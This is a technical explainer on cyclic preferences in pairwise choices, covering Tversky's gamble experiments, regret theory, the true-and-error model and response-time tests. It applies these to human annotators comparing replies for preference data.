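A lexicographic rule compares options on one attribute and uses a second only to break ties, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters are the same. In a lexicographic semiorder, the second attribute also decides when the difference on the first is too small to count.

Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, and so ignores differences of 3 points or less. If two applicants are that close, the employer picks the more experienced one.

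| Applicant | IQ score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z on experience, but Z beats X because a 6-point difference is too large to ignore. The employer applies one rule throughout, so repeating the comparisons will produce the same cycle. The annotator in the boiler example may have followed a similar rule, ignoring one extra paragraph of detail but not two.

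Tversky also describes a longer cycle. A car buyer who plans to spend $2,089 on a basic model adds power steering for $78, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, because each addition seems small next to the price of the car. Further extras bring the total to $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic car, because the extras together aren't worth $504.

### Weighing every difference

Cycles can also arise when people ignore nothing. In Tversky's additive difference model, the annotator finds the difference between the options on each attribute, decides how much that difference matters, and adds up the results:

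v(x,y) = φ₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + φ₂[u₂(x) − u₂(y)] + …

Here u₁(x) is the value of x on the first attribute, and φ₁ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. The annotator prefers x if the total, v(x,y), is positive. Swapping the options flips the sign of every term, and so also of the total.

Suppose that reply B is one unit more accurate than A but one unit less brief, and that C differs from B in the same way. The annotator counts a lead of d units as d² in accuracy and 1.5d in brevity. Between A and B, or B and C, brevity outweighs accuracy by 1.5 to 1, so the annotator prefers A to B and B to C. Between A and C, accuracy outweighs brevity by 4 to 3, so the annotator prefers C to A. These preferences form a cycle even though the annotator takes full account of both attributes in every comparison.

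Tversky proved that this model rarely guarantees transitivity:

- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two attributes, φ₁ and φ₂ must be the same function, apart from a change of scale.
- With three or more, every φ must be a straight line, which turns the model back into ordinary utility with one score per option.

If people weigh three or more attributes this way and even one of the functions is curved, some set of possible options will produce a cycle. A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the functions may have difficulty finding that set.

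### Regret and the most probable winner

In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, people compare what two gambles would pay in each possible situation, and large differences matter more than in proportion to their size. Consider three bets on one roll of a die:

| Roll | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| 3 or 4 | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| 5 or 6 | £20 | £0 | £10 |

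Each bet pays £0, £10 or £20 with equal probability, so anyone who valued the bets separately would be indifferent. Regret theory instead gives

v(x,y) = Σ p(s) × Q[x(s) − y(s)]

where p(s) is the probability of situation s, x(s) is what x pays in it, and Q measures how much a difference matters. Suppose a £20 difference matters four times as much as a £10 difference. When the person compares A with B, the £20 advantage of A on a 5 or 6 counts for 4, and the two £10 advantages of B count for 1 each. A therefore wins. B beats C and C beats A in the same way. If a £20 difference mattered only twice as much, all three comparisons would be ties.

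Someone who ignores the size of the differences and picks whichever bet is more likely to pay more has the opposite cycle. B pays more than A on four of the six rolls, A pays more than C on four, and C pays more than B on four.

Choosing the most probable winner can produce a cycle even when the gambles are independent. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used these three, in which each payoff has a one-third chance:

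| Gamble | Payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

X pays more than Y whenever X pays £15 (probability 2/3). Y pays more than Z whenever Z pays £5 (also 2/3). Z pays more than X if Z pays £27 (1/3) or if Z pays £5 and X pays £3 (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), which adds up to 5/9. Each gamble is therefore more likely than not to pay more than the next one in the cycle. Choosing the gamble that is more likely to pay more suits a broker whose manager pays a bonus for picking whichever of two portfolios does better.

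Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that regret theory and several competing theories are special cases of v(x,y). In salience theory, for example, people give extra weight to payoff differences that stand out, so the value of a gamble depends on what they compare it with. Some models used to train language models learn a v(x,y) from data without assuming any of these theories.

### When the other option changes the judgment

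The second option can also change how an annotator judges the first. In *Rational Choice in Context*, Sher, McKenzie and colleagues argue that the standard rules of rational choice assume people have the same information in every context, but that the set of options often provides information. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie had already applied this idea to transitivity in 2015.

Suppose reply A to a question about a boiler is well written but leaves out a warning about gas leaks. B is less well written and mentions the danger in passing. C is clumsy but opens with the warning. The annotator picks A over B without noticing the omission, and B over C because both cover the danger and B reads better. But C's opening makes the omission in A obvious, so the annotator picks C over A.

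This cycle doesn't come from random error, and new annotators asked the same questions would probably produce it too. But it is less clearly a cyclic preference than the employer's, because the annotator knew more in one comparison than in another. An annotator who remembers the warning will prefer B to A from then on, and the cycle will disappear.

### Five gambles designed to produce cycles

Tversky designed five gambles to produce cycles in people who ignore small differences in the odds:

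| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the odds only as a black sector on a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the difference in odds between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

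To find such people, he gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a pretest with the four neighboring pairs and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. Eight usually chose the larger prize in at least three of the neighboring pairs but usually chose e over a. They returned for five weekly sessions and chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times in all. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

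Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Five participants' violations were statistically significant by Tversky's test.

The spacing of the gambles also seemed to matter. Tversky gave another 36 students the pretest with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the criterion with the original set, 6 when the gaps in the odds were twice as large, and 8 when the gaps between prizes were smaller. He would expect this pattern if people overlook small differences in odds but notice larger ones, although the counts are small.

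In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky used a pretest to select 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each one ignored, and created new applicant profiles around that threshold. Of the triples, 30.7% were cyclic. The best-fitting lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%, while the best-fitting probabilities that satisfied weak transitivity predicted 19.9%.

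None of the students in the second experiment realized that they had chosen in cycles. One who saw the record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the lexicographic semiorder "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained. A person can therefore regret a cycle and still approve of the rule that produced it, which makes it harder to interpret experiments that ask people to correct their choices.

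There is a well-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. Someone who prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and would end up with the original option and less money. Tversky accepted this argument but doubted that his participants were irrational, because a shortcut that fails on specially designed gambles may save effort and work well elsewhere. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) goes further, arguing that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

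### Reanalyses of the 1969 data

Later researchers disagreed about how many of the eight participants had really violated transitivity. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne ran the corrected test mentioned earlier and found only one significant violation of weak transitivity. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with more accurate methods in *Violations of transitive preference* and found three.

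Bayesian analyses have given more support to Tversky's original conclusion. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models and found that the one representing his conclusion did best. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out their mixture model. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober considered that model and found strong evidence against weak transitivity for six participants and against the triangle inequality for three.

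Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality themselves. Participant 3 clearly violated it (p = 0.01) and participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05). The researchers suggest that participant 3's violation could be a false positive, especially since Tversky had picked the eight people most likely to choose in cycles. If the mixture model were true for all eight, at least one p-value of 0.01 or less would occur in at most about 8% of such experiments.

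The pretest doesn't invalidate the result for any one person, because the pretest choices didn't count towards it. But it makes the experiment a poor guide to how common cyclic preferences are.

### A model of attribute differences

In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor describe a simplified version of the additive difference model that they and two colleagues fitted to six replications of the gambling experiment. The model fitted most participants very well, and many of them violated weak transitivity in the way it predicted. Many of the transitive participants seemed to choose by a single attribute, either the prize or the odds.

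The model uses the number of steps between two gambles, d, which is 1 for a and b and 4 for a and e. The strength of preference for the larger prize is a straight line:

v = α + βd

The logistic function then turns v into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the line crosses zero between one and four steps, the person prefers the larger prize in close pairs and the better odds in distant pairs, or the reverse. Some triples then form cycles.

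For participant 1, the best-fitting values are α = 2.52 and β = −0.98:

| Steps apart | Predicted share choosing the larger prize | Actual share, averaged over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

Two numbers reproduce ten choice proportions quite closely. A Bradley-Terry model couldn't, because it would make a's advantage over e the largest.

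Ranyard and colleagues compared this model with the two transitivity conditions for all eight participants. In the table, a low p-value means a poor fit:

| Participant | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality | Attribute-difference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
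| 7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Participant 1's choices are compatible with the triangle inequality, so they could have come from a transitive order that changed, as with Jim's advisor. The choices of participants 3 and 6 are harder to explain because they fit neither condition well, but a changing order combined with mistakes could still account for them.

Ranyard and colleagues then extended the comparison to five experiments with 116 participants, including 26 whom the original researchers had screened out after a pretest. A model with cyclic preferences had the most Bayesian support for 41 of the 116, and for 26 of those 41, the best-fitting version also violated the triangle inequality. Part of this advantage comes from the model's precision. Bayesian methods favor a model that predicts ten proportions from two numbers over transitivity conditions that allow a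 wide range of results. A more specific model of changing preference orders might do better than the general condition.

The results are stronger evidence against the lexicographic semiorder than against transitivity. Ranyard and colleagues also fitted a threshold model, in which preference jumps from one level to another at a certain distance instead of shifting gradually. When they compared the two cyclic models, the gradual model had strong support over the threshold model for 31 participants, and the reverse was true for only 4. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. People who choose in cycles may therefore be weighing differences against each other instead of ignoring the small ones.

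### Failures to replicate

Several researchers have reproduced cycles with these gambles. *Do intransitive choices reflect genuinely context-dependent preferences?* reports one such replication and argues that noise around a transitive order can't explain the cycles. Other experiments have found very few. Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave the same gambles to hundreds of people and found that hardly anyone repeated a cyclic pattern. Cycles were slightly more common, though still rare, when a pie chart showed the odds without numbers, as on the original cards.

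This was a serious failure for the priority heuristic, a 2006 theory in which people ignore differences in probability smaller than 10 percentage points. The theory predicts that most people will choose a over c, c over e and e over a.

It is weaker evidence against the claim that a minority have cyclic preferences, because even a cyclic person may not repeat a cycle exactly. Participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. If those answers were independent, this participant would complete the cycle in 36% of rounds, and in both of two given rounds only 13% of the time. But Birnbaum and Gutierrez corrected for errors, so counting exact repetitions doesn't fully explain the difference. How participants were selected probably explains some of it too. Of the 18 unscreened students Regenwetter and colleagues tested, only four violated weak transitivity, even under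 the attribute-difference model.

### Why it helps to predict the cycle

Counting cycles can't distinguish a cyclic annotator from a careless one when there are many options. With thirty replies, at most 27.6% of triples can be cyclic, barely more than the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss. Tversky therefore recommended asking about a few well-chosen options many times and deciding in advance which cycle to look for.

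A theory that specifies the cycle can fail in many more ways than one that predicts only that cycles will occur. For the five gambles, the lexicographic semiorder predicts a different set of cycles for each threshold:

| Differences in odds that the person ignores | Triples that should form cycles |
|---|---|
| One step | abc, bcd, cde |
| Up to two steps | abd, acd, ace, bce, bde |
| Up to three steps | abe, ace, ade |

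The other triples should be transitive, and every cycle should run in the same direction. If participants in the 1969 experiment had chosen by tossing a coin, their violations would have been equally likely to run either way, and all six participants' violations would have matched the predicted direction less than 2% of the time. Unequal error rates can also favor one direction, so a match is stronger evidence against coin tossing than against mistakes in general.

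Ranyard and colleagues checked whether a person's choices in one part of an experiment predicted cycles in another. They based their predictions on pretests in two experiments and, in two others, on the same people's choices among other gambles or under time pressure. A cyclic model fit best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to violate weak transitivity, but for only 4 of the 31 they didn't. Momentary noise is unlikely to produce such a large difference. However, a person who regularly switches between the same transitive orders would also give similar answers in both parts, so the pattern is stable, but the preference may not be cyclic.

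Cycles can also appear when the theory offered to explain them is wrong. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, the most common cycle among X, Y and Z ran opposite to the one that choosing the most probable winner would produce. In the data that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analyzed using response times, people often accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them all in one large trade-off. In one typical cycle, they gave up a little money for slightly better odds several times, then gave up much better odds for a larger prize, which is the reverse of what Tversky predicted for the five gambles.

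Some advance predictions have failed completely. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, tested one with gambles like these:

| Gamble | Chances and prizes |
|---|---|
| Best | 90% for $96, 5% for $14, 5% for $12 |
| Middle | 90% for $96, 10% for $12 |
| Worst | 85% for $96, 5% for $90, 10% for $12 |

In earlier research, about 70% of undergraduates chose the worst gamble over the best, apparently because the worst is described with two large prizes and the best with two small ones. If people noticed which gamble was better in the two simpler comparisons but got the hardest one wrong, they would choose best over middle, middle over worst, and worst over best. Birnbaum and colleagues found that many participants again chose the worst gamble over the best, but after allowing for errors, very few of them, if any, truly had the cyclic preference. They also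 list several experiments in which the cycles that regret theory predicts did not appear.

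## Repeating the questions to separate error from preference

People rarely change their tastes within a few minutes, so an annotator who soon answers the same question differently has probably made a mistake. The true-and-error model relies on this assumption. Researchers ask each question at least twice in a short session and use the reversals to estimate how often the annotator makes mistakes, and can then estimate how often the underlying preference is cyclic. Michael Birnbaum, who has done most to develop the model, built on one that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971.

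### Why choice proportions can't settle it

Tests of weak transitivity and the triangle inequality use only how often the annotator picks each option in a pair. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that these tests can indicate intransitivity when the annotator's preferences are transitive, and can also miss real intransitivity.

Suppose an annotator always prefers A to B and B to C, but answers wrongly on 10% of A-B questions, 10% of B-C questions and 30% of A-C questions. This annotator picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. These shares add up to 2.1, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2 even though the annotator's preference order never changes. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove the violation, because these are the annotator's true choice probabilities.

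Cyclic preferences can also average out to shares that look transitive. Suppose a second annotator never makes mistakes, but has a cyclic preference a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and the order A, B, C the rest. This annotator chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C two thirds of the time each, which satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity.

Counting cycles in single rounds of answers can fail too. Compare the first annotator with a third, who makes mistakes on 10% of questions about every pair. The third annotator has the order A, B, C in three quarters of sessions and a cyclic preference in the rest:

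| | One order, errors of 10%, 10% and 30% | Cyclic in a quarter of sessions, errors of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | 90% | 90% |
| Picks B over C | 90% | 90% |
| Picks C over A | 30% | 30% |
| Gives all three of these answers in one round | 24% | 24% |
| Reverses the A-C answer within a session | 42% | 18% |
| Gives the cycle in both rounds of a session | 6% | 14% |

All eight patterns of answers are equally common for these two annotators, so we could never tell the annotators apart from single rounds, but we can if we ask each question twice.

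### One pair shown twice

Let t be the share of sessions in which the annotator truly prefers A to B, and e the error rate for that pair. The model assumes that the preference stays the same during a session and that mistakes are independent of each other. Two presentations of the pair then have four possible results:

A both times: t(1 − e)² + (1 − t)e²

A, then B: t(1 − e)e + (1 − t)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

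B, then A: te(1 − e) + (1 − t)(1 − e)e = e(1 − e)

B both times: te² + (1 − t)(1 − e)²

A reversal takes one right answer and one wrong answer, whichever option the annotator prefers, so t drops out of the two middle lines. Together they give a reversal rate of 2e(1 − e). An annotator who reverses 18% of answers within a session therefore has an error rate of 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For any reversal rate r up to 50%,

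e = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2

The model is also testable, because it predicts that switches from A to B will be as common as switches from B to A. In the first experiment by Birnbaum and Schmidt, 171 students picked gamble A both times and 69 picked B both times, while 37 switched from A to B and 36 from B to A. With 73 reversals among 313 students, the estimated error rate is 13.5%.

The same data show how errors distort a choice proportion. The students picked B 34% of the time, but by the model's estimate only 28% preferred it. More students preferred A, so more of the mistaken choices went to B.

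### Three pairs

With three options, the annotator can have any of eight true patterns of preference, two of them cyclic. Two rounds of three answers can come out in 8 × 8 = 64 ways. The model calculates the probability of each by going through the eight true patterns and working out which answers would have to be mistakes. For example, the chance that the annotator picks A over B, B over C and C over A in both rounds is

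t(cycle) × (1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²(1 − e₃)² + t(ABC) × (1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²e₃² + six similar terms

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the error rates for A-B, B-C and A-C. If every error rate is 10%, an annotator with this cyclic preference repeats the cycle in 53% of sessions. An annotator with the order A, B, C does so in only 0.7%, because it takes the same mistake twice and no others. A repeated cycle is therefore much stronger evidence than a single one, which that transitive annotator would produce in 8% of rounds.

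The 64 counts are enough to estimate all the error rates and shares, unlike the eight from a single round, and they leave 53 degrees of freedom for checking whether the model fits. To test transitivity, the researcher refits the model with both cyclic shares fixed at zero and uses G² to measure how much worse it fits. This second model still allows the annotator to switch between transitive orders and to make more mistakes on some pairs than others.

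### A rough check

If every pair has the same error rate e, an annotator with a transitive order produces cycles in a fraction e(1 − e) of rounds, as calculated earlier. This is half the reversal rate. The cycle rate is the same for all six orders, so it stays the same even if the annotator's order changes between sessions.

A hypothetical annotator judges three replies in 50 sessions, seeing each pair twice per session. This gives 150 repeated questions and 100 rounds of all three pairs. The annotator reverses 27 of the 150 answers, or 18%. If random error were the only cause of cycles, about 9 of the 100 rounds should be cyclic, but 24 are.

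The next step is to check which pairs the reversals were on. If each pair had nine, the error rates are equal, and mistakes in applying transitive orders are very unlikely to explain 24 cycles. If instead 21 were on A-C and three on each of the other pairs, the error rates would be about 30% for A-C and 3% for the others. Someone with the order A, B, C and those error rates would produce about 28 cycles, so 24 would be unremarkable. The halving rule is useful for a first look, but a surplus of cycles means little until the researcher has checked the error rate for each pair.

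### Butler and Pogrebna's gambles

Birnbaum and Schmidt argued that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks cyclic preferences describe more than five or ten percent of people. Butler and Pogrebna set out to design gambles that would produce cyclic preferences in more than 5% of people. They asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to compare every pair in 11 sets of three gambles, and then to make all 33 choices again after a ranking task. Each set contained a guaranteed amount, a fairly safe gamble and a long shot, with slightly higher average payoffs for the riskier options.

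Depending on the set, between 8% and 59% of the students gave a cycle in the first round, and between 4% and 60% did in the second. These raw rates are hard to interpret because choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The number of students who gave the same cycle in both rounds ranged from 1 to 26.

When Birnbaum fitted the true-and-error model to these choices, the average estimates across the 11 sets were 11% for the cycle that choosing the most probable winner would produce and 18% for the opposite cycle. The case for the 18% is much stronger. It rests mainly on three sets:

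| Set | Students who repeated the opposite cycle | Estimated share who truly had it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 51% | 40–62% |
| 7 | 12 | 34% | 19–52% |
| 10 | 17 | 38% | 24–59% |

The 11% average depends heavily on three sets whose intervals all include zero. In one of them, set 4, the estimate was 37%, although no student gave that cycle in the first round. Only sets 3 and 8 had significant evidence of a cycle, but in set 8 the most-probable-winner rule predicts a transitive order.

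The model also fitted set 4 badly. If preferences had stayed the same, about as many students should have switched into the opposite cycle as out of it. Instead, 33 switched out in the second round and 13 switched in, perhaps because of the ranking task. However, the model fitted sets 7 and 10 well, so the evidence for cyclic preferences doesn't depend on set 4, where the assumption of stable preferences looks weakest.

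Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence, and took no position on which direction cycles should take. That is a reasonable reply on whether cycles exist, but it leaves the theory behind the gambles with little support.

### The same questions 60 times

A group estimate of 18% could mean that 18% of people always have a cyclic preference, or that everyone has one 18% of the time. To find out which, Birnbaum gave four of the sets repeatedly to 24 students, who worked online in April 2020 and each completed 30 short sessions within two hours. Every session included each pair twice, with the positions of the gambles swapped, so each student answered each question 60 times. Birnbaum excluded two students who seemed to be answering at random.

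Error rates averaged 8%, 6% and 8% for the three pairs, but individual estimates ran from zero to 33%. Most of the remaining 22 students were transitive most of the time. The most common pattern was to choose whichever gamble had the smaller gap between its best and worst prizes. About 14% of the estimated preference patterns were cyclic, and seven students had significant evidence of cyclic preferences in at least some sessions or sets:

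| Student | Most-probable-winner cycle | Opposite cycle | Error rates for the three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S12 | 95% | 0% | 4%, 2%, 8% |
| S17 | 52% | 0% | 0%, 4%, 3% |
| S20 | 34% | 11% | 13%, 6%, 9% |
| S23 | 0% | 33% | 5%, 1%, 15% |
| S15 | 0% | 22% | 2%, 3%, 1% |
| S13 | 0% | 19% | 2%, 3%, 0% |
| S18 | 0% | 8% | 4%, 7%, 2% |

These seven were fairly careful, each giving the same answer to at least 83% of repeated questions. None of the seven least consistent students showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences. If carelessness caused the cycles, we would expect the opposite pattern, although cycles are also harder to detect in someone who makes many mistakes.

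The averages hide very different behavior. S12 had nearly the same cyclic preference throughout. S17 gave the cycle in 110 of 120 rounds for two of the sets and a transitive order in 113 of 120 rounds for the other two, so this student's 52% reflects differences between the sets of gambles, not a change of mind. S18 gave the opposite cycle mainly in one set, where it appeared in 19 of 24 rounds during the last 12 sessions.

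S20 changed most abruptly. For 21 sessions, this student's patterns were mixed, with frequent reversals. From session 22 to the end, S20 gave the most-probable-winner cycle in 71 of 72 rounds. The display listed the prizes for red, white and blue marbles in separate columns, and each gamble in the cycle paid more than the next on two of the three colors. Counting colors may just have been a quick way to finish a long task, but S20 applied this cyclic rule almost without error.

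The triangle inequality doesn't detect this. Over all 30 sessions, S20's three shares added up to between 1.5 and 1.8 for every set, within the limits of 1 and 2. S18 and S23 also satisfied the inequality, so anyone who looked only at choice proportions would have missed three of the seven.

Fourteen of the 22 students also seemed to change their preferences during the experiment. On average, students reversed 13.5% of answers within a session and 18.1% between sessions. The model predicts this pattern if preferences are more stable over a few minutes than over two hours.

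The kind of cycle differed between the two studies. For the same four sets, the estimated share of the opposite cycle was 33% among the Warwick students but 5% in Birnbaum's study, which used a different population and a display that made it easy to compare prizes color by color. Both studies found cyclic preferences, but the estimate from one would have poorly predicted the estimate from the other.

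### What the model counts as an error

The model counts any answer that an annotator gives consistently within a session as a true preference, even if it comes from a misunderstanding. Birnbaum's sessions contained two questions with an obviously better answer. One offered a choice between $8 for certain and a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. Two students who agreed with themselves on 99% of repeated questions picked the worse option in these tests every time. The model would record almost no error for them, and it would also count a cycle caused by an overlooked flaw as a true preference.

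Another problem is that annotators may recognize a question and copy their first answer. They then repeat their mistakes as well, which makes the error rate look too low and the cycles look more deliberate than they are. Birnbaum and Schmidt ran their second experiment on paper, where participants could look back at earlier answers. In one set of gambles, the estimated error rates were only 2%, 4% and 5%, and the estimate that 2% of people had a cyclic preference was statistically significant. That estimate rests on two people who gave the same cycle twice, and either could have made one mistake and copied it. Annotators probably remember chatbot replies more easily than gambles, so copying is a serious concern for annotation.

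Spacing the repeats further apart makes the annotator less likely to answer from memory, but it also gives their preferences more time to change. No interval completely avoids both problems.

### If preferences change within a session

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, first tested the model on simulated people whose preferences were stable within each session but could change between sessions. Some always had transitive preferences and others sometimes had cyclic ones, but their choice proportions were almost identical. The model estimated the share of each preference pattern to within two percentage points.

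*Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* (Birnbaum and Quan, 2020) tested the model on simulated data that violated its assumptions. In some simulations preferences could change in the middle of a session, and in others the error rate depended on what the person preferred. The model still correctly separated transitive from cyclic processes in every case. Preference changes within a session inflated the estimated error rates but had surprisingly little effect on the estimated shares of preference patterns. When one pattern had a higher error rate than the others, the model underestimated how common it was.

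The tests of fit also detected every violation, but each simulated data set had 10,000 sessions. A researcher with 30 sessions could easily miss them. Birnbaum and Quan say they have no general proof, and some transitive processes do lead the model to a wrong conclusion.

Suppose Jim asks his advisor, from the earlier example of changing orders, every question twice in one sitting, and she imagines a randomly chosen teaching day each time she answers. Her answers are then independent, and she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. The true-and-error model fits these answers perfectly if she is assumed to always have a cyclic preference and to make mistakes on a third of questions. No version with only transitive preferences fits. Jim would therefore conclude from the model that she had a cyclic preference when she never did, and the test of fit would not reveal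 the problem.

Independent draws from transitive orders must satisfy the triangle inequality, so they can look like a constant cyclic preference only if the estimated error rates average at least a third. S12's error rates averaged about 5%, which rules out this explanation. A constant cycle with error rates of 35% is much more suspect, especially if the annotator reverses answers as often within sessions as between them. The earlier dispute over independence matters here too, because the true-and-error model is most informative when answers within a session depend on a shared preference.

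### How many repeats an annotation project needs

Estimating an error rate takes fairly few repeated questions. If an annotator answers 100 pairs twice and reverses 18 of them, the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 6% to 15%. With 400 pairs and the same reversal rate, it narrows to about 8% to 12%. The pairs can all be different if the project needs only an overall rate.

Showing that one annotator has a cyclic preference takes far more work. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, simulated people who had a cyclic preference about half the time or more, and checked how often different analyses detected it. Each session included three pairs, shown twice:

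| Analysis | Detected with 12 sessions | Detected with 24 sessions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test | 40–45% | 56–62% | about 1% |
| Bootstrap confidence intervals | 44–51% | 70–76% | under 1% |
| Bayesian, each person separately | 49–61% | 70–82% | up to 2% |
| Bayesian, people analyzed together | 57–77% | 70–89% | up to 2% |

The Bayesian rows count only Bayes factors above 10. The last method assumes that people's preferences have something in common, so each person's answers help estimate the other people's preferences. It did better than analyzing each person separately in most of the simulations, and Schramm recommends it when several people answer the same questions.

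Twenty-four sessions require 144 answers about just three replies. Even then, the best method could miss more than a tenth of people who were cyclic half the time, and would miss more of those who were cyclic less often. S18's 8% was statistically significant partly because Birnbaum combined four similar sets, giving 120 pairs of rounds.

No project could do this for every prompt, so it is more practical to ask about many sets of three replies and show each pair twice. For 100 sets, that takes 600 answers. If the annotator has a transitive order in every set and an error rate of 10%, fewer than one set should produce the same cycle twice. If the annotator's preferences are truly cyclic in 10 of the sets, about six of the 100 should.

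Six repeated cycles wouldn't prove that the annotator has cyclic preferences, though, because a transitive annotator with a 30% error rate when comparing the best and worst replies in each set, and 10% on the other pairs, would also produce about six. The number of reversals would help to distinguish the two. The transitive annotator should reverse about 78 of the 300 repeated answers, and the one with cyclic preferences about 54. This design can estimate how common cyclic preferences are across the annotator's work, but it can't show with much confidence which particular sets are cyclic. To find out, the project would have to ask the annotator about those sets again.

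## Using response times to separate error from preference

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, and make more mistakes on those choices. A quick answer is therefore more likely to reflect a clear preference. If an annotator keeps picking A over B, B over C and C over A, and does so quickly each time, random error is an unlikely explanation. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used this idea to build a test for cyclic preferences.

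Choices alone may not be enough to separate error from preference. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that a large class of models with nontransitive preferences predicts the same choice probabilities as a model of transitive but random choice. They suggest decision times as one source of further evidence.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues began with a rough check on data from two older experiments in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. They called a pair fast if a person's average time on it was below that person's median time for all choices. Weak stochastic transitivity is violated when a person's majority choices form a cycle. Of these violations, 54% contained only fast pairs in the data from Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015), as did 90% in the data from Kalenscher and colleagues (2010).

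It would help to know how many transitive sets of choices also contained only fast choices. An annotator can choose quickly because the two options are easy to compare, rather than because the preference is strong. The main test avoids this problem by comparing response times only within the same pair.

### The condition for a revealed preference

Suppose an annotator has chosen between x and y many times. The answers reveal a preference for x if, for every time limit t, the annotator chose x within that limit at least as often as y:

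p(x,y) × F_x(t) ≥ p(y,x) × F_y(t), whatever the limit t

F_x(t) is the share of the annotator's choices of x that took no longer than t, and F_y(t) is the corresponding share for y. The preference is strict if x is ahead for at least one t.

For example, suppose the annotator picks x 12 times and y 8 times. Whether this reveals a preference depends on how quickly the annotator picked y:

| Time limit | Choices of x | Choices of y if they were slow | Choices of y if they were fast |
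|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 seconds | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| No limit | 12 | 8 | 8 |

If the annotator chose y slowly, x is ahead at every time limit and the condition holds. If the annotator chose y quickly, y is ahead at the one-second limit, so the condition fails and the annotator's preference remains unknown.

With no time limit, the condition only requires x to win at least half of the answers, so it can't reveal a preference against the majority. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a cycle of revealed preferences a revealed transitivity violation. Unless every pair is exactly tied, such a cycle also violates weak stochastic transitivity, but many violations of weak stochastic transitivity are not revealed transitivity violations.

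### Why the shape of the noise doesn't matter

If the noise in an annotator's choices is skewed, the option they pick most often may not be the one they prefer on average. Suppose an annotator prefers x 60% of the time, with a strength of about 1, and y the other 40%, with a strength of about 3. They usually pick x, but their average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favors y.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives a realistic example of a person choosing between 1 unit of money for certain and a 5% chance of 20 units. The person's taste for risk varies from one occasion to the next. In this example, they take the certain amount 60% of the time, even though the gamble has the higher average utility.

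Response times can reveal this kind of noise because people answer faster when their preference is strong. In the 60/40 example, the annotator would choose y faster than x, so the condition would fail.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let V be the strength of preference for x over y on one occasion, so that the annotator picks x when V is positive and y when it is negative. The average of V is v(x,y), the underlying strength of preference. Stronger preferences give faster answers, so choosing x within a time limit t means that V is above some value s, and choosing y within t means that V is below −s. If the condition holds for every t, then V is at least as likely to be above s as below −s, for every s. The average of V can be written as

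v(x,y) = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds

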